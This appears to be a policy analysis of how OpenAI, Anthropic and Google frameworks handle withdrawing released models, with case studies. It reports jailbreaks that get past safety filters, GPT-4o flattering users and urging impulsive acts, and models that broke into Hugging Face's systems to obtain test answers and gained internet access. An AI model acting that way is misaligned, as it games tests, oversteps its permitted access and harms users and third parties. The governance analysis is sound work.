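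OpenAI's wording is softer than the code's in several places. Signatories agree to run light tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" do so. The code calls for an updated report every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI will instead decide every six months whether an update is needed, and it can skip one if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, a qualification the code lacks. Near misses are also grounds for an update under the code, but OpenAI's examples include only serious incidents.

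OpenAI is still bound by the code it signed. It describes the public document as a summary of its full European framework, which could contain a procedure for withdrawing models. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their frameworks, so regulators could hold OpenAI to such a procedure, but customers could not use an unpublished one to plan for losing a model they depend on.

The same problem affects OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which response teams "mitigate and contain" incidents if necessary. OpenAI defines incidents more broadly here than the law does, so the plan might well cover a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited. But OpenAI hasn't published the plan, so outsiders can't tell whether containment includes switching off a model for everyone.

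In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI listed technical controls for rapid mitigation among its incident response capabilities. This suggests that OpenAI could restrict a model quickly, but doesn't indicate when it would choose to.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls its voluntary policy. The compliance framework sets out capability levels, safeguards, protection of model weights and responses to safety incidents.

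Anthropic's compliance framework also covers more risks than its Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026, Anthropic listed cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects, and the policy has no threshold for either. The framework would therefore be the more relevant document if a released model turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's public descriptions of the framework mention mitigation and incident response but not withdrawal.

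When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, it removed its de-deployment clause. The law did not prevent this because the clause was in the company's voluntary policy. If the clause had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish and justify the change, which would at least have drawn attention to it.

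Two details on Anthropic's transparency page help fill gaps in the voluntary policy. Anthropic says its Risk Reports cover "whether to continue AI development and deployment", which supports the view that its leaders can use them to decide whether a released model stays available. The company also gives employees an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. An employee who learned of the nerve agent jailbreak could use that system even if nobody had broken the Responsible Scaling Policy.

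Google had published no separate compliance document by mid-2026, according to Nolan. It presumably relies on its Frontier Safety Framework for compliance in California. If so, the framework's statements about released models carry legal weight there, unlike those in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Google also seems to have written version 3.1 of the framework with Europe in mind. Under that version, Google reassesses an updated model if new capabilities could undermine "the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which is almost exactly the code's wording.

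Google says it manages risk "both before and after deployment", though only "as appropriate". It automatically treats a model as acceptable if the model falls below all of Google's capability levels. If Google had wrongly classified the chatbot as below them, the June discovery would remove the basis for accepting it, and Google would have to judge whether its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

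For a model that could be misused, Google weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it offers the model, what other public models can do and how often similar harm has occurred. Because breadth of access counts, Google has a reason to limit the chatbot to vetted laboratories, which might make the risk acceptable. If rival chatbots were just as capable and poorly protected, though, Google could conclude that its own added little danger and leave it running. Anthropic needs approval from its Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to rely heavily on that argument in a Risk Report, but Google names no equivalent check.

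## How far the wording binds the companies

How far a safety framework binds a company depends largely on its verbs. A company that writes "we will restrict the model" has made a promise that outsiders can later check, while one that writes "we may restrict the model" remains free to do nothing.

### Duties, permissions, intentions and silences

The table sorts the passages that matter most for a released model. The last column lists questions that the company leaves open.

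| Framework | Duties | Permissions | Statements of intent | Silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months"; on biological and chemical protections, "we will maintain equally or more robust measures" | After a confirmed breach with a material safety risk, "we may provide public notice" | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | What happens to a model whose risks outweigh its benefits |
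| OpenAI, version 2 | If safeguards seem to be failing, "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | If a rival releases a poorly protected model, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | "We expect to continuously improve our safeguards over time" | Whether customers keep access during a review; what happens to a released model at the Critical threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Material updates to a safety case will be submitted" to reviewers | Safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | What follows when new evidence invalidates a risk assessment |

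Most of the duties concern reviews and reports. Only Anthropic's promise to maintain its biological and chemical protections limits the model itself, but it appears in a column of Anthropic's policy headed "our plan as a company", which, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The closest commitment elsewhere is that Anthropic will keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic could therefore weaken a filter and comply by reporting the change. The policy also says Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but this does not cover temporary changes.

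Statements of intent have some value, because a company may fulfil them without being bound to. Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are not "hard commitments", but it met its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months before the target date. It had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

Anthropic also promises to commission, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can check that a Risk Report came out on time, but Anthropic excludes questions of substance from the review, such as whether it was right to leave a model online.

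### Two meanings of "deploy"

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. If "deploy" means launch, the promise applies only at launch, whatever anyone discovers later. If it means supply the model to customers, the promise applies for as long as OpenAI supplies it, and a safeguard that fails after launch could put OpenAI in breach.

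OpenAI does not define "deployment". It seems mostly to mean launches, since it requires models to have safeguards "before they are deployed" and describes its leaders as making "go/no-go decisions". But it also refers to the "deployment conditions of an existing model", which suggests that deployment continues after launch. The launch reading fits the text better, although a model with broken safeguards is just as dangerous after launch as at launch.

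Under the launch reading, OpenAI could also face more scrutiny for changing a flawed model than for leaving it running, because it may have to assess the update as a new deployment.

Anthropic uses "deploy" and "deployment" without defining them, sometimes to mean launching a model and sometimes to mean keeping it available. In some cases it must publish a separate risk analysis "when we publicly deploy a model", which clearly refers to a launch. But it also says its Risk Reports explain how it decided "whether to continue AI development and deployment", which refers to deployment that has already started.

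Of the three companies, only Google provides a glossary, which defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". Reviewers must accept the residual risk before an external deployment, so under this definition the rule covers only the release itself. Google describes its process as "designed to ensure that residual risk remains at acceptable levels", and "remains" suggests a continuing aim, but Google does not say what anyone must do if the risk stops being acceptable.

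### Standards without numbers

OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, by which it means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not say how likely such harm may remain once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risks. Under the framework, staff choose how to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. The threshold could be an exact figure, such as a maximum time for patching a known jailbreak, but OpenAI does not promise to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell when a released model fails to meet it.

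Google requires risk to be at an "acceptable level" and concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a developer has contained the risk, and admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. Two careful teams applying the same framework could therefore study the same jailbreak, disagree about whether the model was still safe enough, and both comply.

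Even a numerical threshold can leave room for judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research includes a test of whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company's August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

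On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a US securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The policy permits this because the test covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. But even a numerical threshold is hard for outsiders to check when it depends on a private forecast.

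It can also be unclear when a rule takes effect. OpenAI's firmest rule is that it must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. The framework calls for extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, but does not state whether OpenAI must halt development when it cannot rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI put many of Astra's jobs on hold anyway. The rule also allows OpenAI to resume development once it has "specified" the safeguards, even if it has not built them.

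### Exceptions based on competitors

All three companies can take other developers' models into account when deciding how much protection their own models need. OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions. It may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system in the same field without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

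These conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to use the exception to justify leaving a broken safeguard in place. If anyone can get past its biological weapons filter, the company will struggle to show that its model is better protected than a rival's. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges a model's safeguards. The group could therefore find a mediocre safeguard sufficient because rivals' safeguards are worse, without formally using the exception or meeting its conditions.

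Anthropic relies more on procedure. It must explain how the comparison with a rival affected its judgement and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, it also needs approval from its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not promise to stay better protected than the rival it cites, but it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models.

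Anthropic's duty to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, also depends on its competitors. The duties to delay in Appendix A apply if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if every competitor with such a model has strong precautions. Neither applies if one close competitor lacks them. That situation seems at least as likely as the other two, and it is probably the most dangerous.

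Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often lack the information to tell whether they apply. A company that is ahead can also stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The November announcement may bring the commitments closer to being triggered, because they cover models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". But Zinner notes that the filing identifies neither the future models nor when Anthropic expects the acceleration.

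Google can also count a rival's weaker protection in its own favour when it judges the risk of misuse. It does not require a public announcement or promise to stay ahead of the rival. Its examples of what to consider when assessing deployment safeguards against misalignment and automated AI research do not include other companies' models. That seems sensible, since a model that resists human control inside Google is no safer because another company has one too.

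### The power to rewrite the rules

Anthropic has the strictest procedure for amending its framework, because its Board must approve every change. The company must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. It still published four more versions within five months of releasing version 3.0 in February 2026.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The framework does not require Board approval, although the Board could presumably reverse the decision. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish changes, though California law requires it to publish material ones. Google "may" update its framework after each yearly review, and does not say which corporate bodies check the new version.

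None of the three companies has to wait before a new version of its framework takes effect. Anthropic could publish a weaker rule and rely on it the same day, if its directors agreed. A company in the middle of an incident could therefore usually avoid breaking its framework by changing it first, though this would be embarrassing and customers and employees might well object. A company could guard against the temptation by making any change that weakens a commitment take effect only after, say, 60 days.

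Incidents can also lead a company to strengthen its rules, as OpenAI set out to do after the Hugging Face breach. But until OpenAI publishes replacement rules, customers don't know which of its current promises will remain in the new version.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines the strength of OpenAI's wording through affordances, the actions that an object or a text makes possible or encourages. The researchers graded the framework's affordances on a scale from "allows", the weakest, through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They used the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, to see which risks OpenAI addresses.

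The researchers found that the framework requests research and evaluation for only a small minority of AI risks and does not demand them for any. It requests systematic tests of whether models could enable cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons or AI self-improvement. For nuclear and radiological weapons, and for models going "rogue", it requests research but not systematic tests. The researchers also concluded that the framework encourages deploying systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

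The conclusion about the chief executive follows directly from the text, although the Board can reverse a decision. The narrow coverage is a less serious criticism, because OpenAI deliberately limits the framework to risks that meet five criteria, including severity and measurability, and a broad catalogue will always contain many risks that don't. The point about Medium capabilities is the hardest to accept, because OpenAI dropped that rating in version 2, and requiring no special safeguards below the High threshold is different from encouraging a release.

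The title seems fair for released models, since OpenAI guarantees that it will review failing safeguards but not that the review will lead to any particular protection. The title may seem too strong for models awaiting release, because OpenAI says that those at the High threshold "must have" adequate safeguards before deployment. But the chief executive makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk, so deployment depends heavily on one person's judgement.

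*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum post, is more sympathetic to version 2 but reaches a similar conclusion. It praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. Its main complaint about the safeguards is that OpenAI generally does not say how sure it must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was better in this respect because it required equal assurance for temporary measures.

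### The case for flexible wording

Companies have good reasons to avoid fixed rules. Threats change, and Anthropic has had to drop or revise some of its most precise rules. In 2024, it dropped its sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. It also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. In July, it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

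A fixed rule on withdrawal could go wrong in the same way. If a company had to withdraw a model after every confirmed jailbreak, hospitals and small businesses could lose a useful tool over one that produced only mildly offensive text. Staff might also become reluctant to confirm jailbreaks. Google argues for flexibility more broadly, saying it cannot always predict what protection future models will need.

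In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that voluntary policies can influence lawmakers without "commitments being ironclad". He had hoped that governments willing to act would treat companies' practices as a minimum, and that the practices would still do some good if governments were unwilling. This is a reasonable defence of publishing flexible policies, but customers and potential victims need to know what the company will do in the near term.

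A company can commit to a result while staying flexible about its methods. For example, Anthropic could have updated the list of temporary measures in version 2.2 every month without weakening its promise to withdraw a model if those measures failed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He describes Anthropic's own steps in this direction as voluntary and says the company hopes "to formalize over time". He also writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Under the current frameworks, whether they hold it back depends heavily on their willingness to do so.

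### An example: two weeks without a fix

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot on 1 March. It knows that the chatbot could help novices make biological weapons, so it has added the safeguards that its framework calls for. On 1 April, outside researchers show the company a prompt that reliably gets past these safeguards. A fix will not be ready until 15 April, and nobody is known to have misused the prompt.

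The company would first have to check the report. OpenAI requires itself to do this but sets no deadline. Anthropic has no specific rule for such a report, and Google may update its risk assessment but does not have to.

By 2 April, the researchers' findings have held up, and Anthropic has to consider whether it is breaking its own rules. It promises filters at least as robust as its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers. If the prompt would have got past those too, Anthropic might still be meeting that standard. It also expects to be able to argue that its products do not make individuals significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It probably cannot make that argument for now, but it has said it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

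OpenAI's safeguards would probably no longer sufficiently minimise the risk, but OpenAI would be breaking its rule only if "deploy" includes continuing to offer a released model. Google's reviewers accepted the risk before release, and under Google's definition of deployment, they do not have to accept it again.

All three companies may restrict the chatbot until 15 April, but none has to. They could block biology questions or limit the chatbot to vetted laboratories. OpenAI can also put the case on its fast track, and its Safety Advisory Group can recommend different conditions of use. Google aims to inform the authorities about serious unmitigated risks, and that aim seems to apply here. However, the company could also decide that its chatbot adds little risk because a rival's is just as capable and less protected.

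Suppose the company blocks biology questions on 3 April, and the next day the researchers get round the block by disguising their questions as cookery. The narrower measure has failed, and the fix is still eleven days away. No current framework addresses this situation. Each chief executive could surely switch the chatbot off, but could also leave it on without clearly breaking a rule.

After the repair, Anthropic would probably mention the two-week incident in its next Risk Report. It must report noteworthy changes in its practices, but it could argue that attackers beat its safeguards without any such change. OpenAI's framework does not require a public account of the incident, though the company has since said it will disclose safeguard failures where possible and appropriate. Google must send any material update to the safety case for internal review, but it does not have to publish the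 update.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would have had to decide whether the chatbot still met the required standard. It might have decided that it did, because the standard allowed for jailbreaks that Anthropic could fix quickly enough, and the policy did not say whether two weeks was quick enough. That decision would have been hard to defend if the jailbreak had reliably given users help with biological weapons. If Anthropic had found the safeguards inadequate, it would have had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

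Blocking biology questions on 3 April would have been one permitted way to do this. Once the researchers got round the block, Anthropic would have needed another measure that worked. Without one, it would have had to withdraw the chatbot and give customers an older, less capable model until the fix was ready on 15 April.

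## Whether any of these provisions has been used

No company appears to have used its safety framework to restrict or withdraw a released model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each removed a released model, or a version of one, from at least one product since 2025, but for reasons outside their frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cited their frameworks for some expensive decisions, all about models that had not yet gone on sale.

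A company has used its framework on a released model if it restricted or withdrew access that people outside the company already had, did so because of a risk the framework covers, and gave the framework as a reason. The last condition is strict, since a company can follow its framework without mentioning it. But companies also restrict models to end bad publicity or obey an order, and those decisions are poor evidence of what they would do without that pressure.

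### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

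By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would soon be for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI did not name the person who ordered it.

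The ChatGPT rollback was close to the sequence in Anthropic's old de-deployment clause. OpenAI tried a quick partial fix first, then restored an older version when that was not enough. It was also about as easy as a rollback can be, because users kept access to ChatGPT and returned to the version they had used the week before.

Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The flattery became clear after two days of ordinary use. A dangerous ability in chemistry would probably take longer to notice, because most users would never ask about it.

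The rollback meets only the first condition. OpenAI had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the update, but flattery falls outside the three fields that the framework covers. OpenAI's account of the episode distinguishes the framework's risks from "more subtle or emerging issues" such as changes in tone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a different reason for the rollback, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and made the model supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI has since promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, but as part of its general review process.

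### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. That autumn, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her and made up links to news articles (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire*, 2025). Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio. The OECD's incident record, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), dates the case to 31 October.

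Google explained in a post on X on 1 November that it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended (quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, 2025). Developers could still use Gemma through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

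In a letter of 19 November to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Senator Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had called such errors unavoidable and the removal a sufficient remedy, and she rejected both claims. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. If that is even roughly right, removing the model from one website left nearly all the copies in place. The removal may have been adequate for Google's stated purpose of stopping casual users from treating Gemma as a source of facts, but if the model had had a dangerous ability, it would have done almost nothing to stop people from using it.

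Google DeepMind's capability levels do not cover false statements about a politician, and Google did not mention its framework in the post. Like the GPT-4o rollback, the case meets only the first condition.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most complete withdrawal came in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer three days after releasing them on 9 June. The two were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

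Anthropic was obeying a US government order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order required Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

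The order gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic believed the order concerned a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

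Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. Its test results make the recall look disproportionate, but nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in restoring access to its product.

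On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearance while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

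By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The withdrawal meets the first condition. The second is debatable, because the danger was cyberattacks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. The withdrawal clearly fails the third, because Anthropic cited a government order that it disagreed with. If Anthropic alone had made the decision, it would probably have left Fable 5 running while it trained the classifier.

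Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos is still the best evidence of how fast a company can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so the shutdown took about seven hours at most.

Anthropic could not withdraw the models from only some people because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. A company that wanted to restrict a chatbot to vetted laboratories would have the same problem unless it had checked its customers beforehand. Mythos 5 may have come back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because Anthropic already knew who its users were. Fable 5's return depended partly on other companies. Anthropic restored it in its own products on 1 July, but could promise only to restore it on Amazon's,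 Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible.

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
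- how easily other people can find it

For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promised to start introducing preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A new team would provide round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. These commitments partly make up for the lack of a severity threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but even in that case Anthropic does not mention withdrawing the model.

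In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The limit applied from launch, so no existing customer lost access. Both of the government's interventions that June were about cybersecurity, and neither relied on a company's framework.

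### After the attacks on outside systems

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, also took part. OpenAI's response is therefore the closest thing to a real test of its rules for released models.

OpenAI restricted the prototype at once. In an incident statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI listed no restriction on the public version of Sol. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, states that the events did not affect the functionality or availability of OpenAI's products.

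OpenAI also updated Sol that month. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company rated the new version High in cybersecurity and gave it the same safeguards it had described for the original. The July version stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for leaving Sol alone. The models were tested with weakened refusals and without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the incident was not evidence that those protections had failed. Sol also played a smaller part in the attack than the prototype did. But the incident was evidence of what Sol could do if someone got past its protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* had relied partly on tests in which Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself.

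OpenAI promised that its Safety Advisory Group and the Board's Safety and Security Committee would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework after the investigation. It still rated Sol as High in August, so it evidently did not think the incident had moved Sol over the Critical threshold. The case meets the first condition. OpenAI also invoked its framework, but for a review, and no restriction followed.

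eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings in the August Risk Report, partly because of such incidents, but does not appear to have restricted any public model in response.

Anthropic relaxed one restriction on Fable 5 that summer. The model handed users' questions on certain biology topics to a less capable model. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly to help people with everyday questions about health and education. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, switching to a less capable model was a temporary measure. In Fable 5, it is a normal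 part of the product, and Anthropic can tighten or loosen it without treating the change as an emergency.

### The argument over OpenAI's Critical threshold

Some critics thought the Hugging Face attack should have triggered the strictest rule in OpenAI's framework, which requires development to halt at the Critical threshold. Nolan interviewed three of them (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean…*, 25 July 2026).

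A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the internal model very much appeared to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favoured the critics, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

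Johnson also saw how OpenAI could argue that the models did not meet the definition. The words "of all severity levels" might require more serious exploits than the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. The attack was also on only a few companies' systems, which falls short of many critical systems.

The second definition fits the incident better. OpenAI had given the models a test to pass, and they worked out for themselves how to break into another company to find the answers. But OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that many copies of the models had shared discoveries and used an enormous amount of computation. The threshold describes what "a model" can do, and OpenAI does not specify whether many copies working together count as one.

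OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and said it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High. It did not separately mention the prototype, the model Calvin had asked about.

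The critics had raised a related complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. They said the company had failed to add the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI answered that those protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. The July incident made this defence harder to repeat for later models, because the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly ran by themselves for days.

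In both disputes, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model had met it. A ruling for the critics in July might have stopped some research, but it would not necessarily have changed anything for Sol's customers, because the rule mentions only development.

### Decisions about models not yet released

Companies have cited their frameworks more readily before a launch than after one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could seriously help a beginner make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The safeguards included classifiers aimed at a narrow set of dangerous topics and stronger security for the model's weights.

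Anthropic largely followed its policy as written, and said it acted because it had doubts about the test results. The case does not meet the first condition because Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards already in place, so nobody had to give up a version without them.

According to OpenAI, in August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

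The Preparedness Framework was one reason for the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The Hugging Face attack was another reason, though OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm's systems, which would have been a good reason to slow down anyway.

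OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI did not withdraw any model from customers during either pause.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that internal testing had shown the model did not meet safety standards, and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Cancelling a flagship model just before the conference was surely embarrassing, but no customers lost access to it because it had never been released.

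Google made a similar choice two days later. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, also applies to new models.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the three conditions to each case. In the last column, "unclear" means public reports do not settle whether the company relied on its framework.

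| Case | Already released? | Access restricted or withdrawn over a risk the framework covers? | Framework given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | No; OpenAI rolled it back over flattery | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No | No; Anthropic added safeguards at launch | Yes |
| Gemma, October–November 2025 | Yes | No; Google removed it from one website over false statements | No |
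| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | No; OpenAI rejected the critics' reading | Cited only to defend the existing safeguards |
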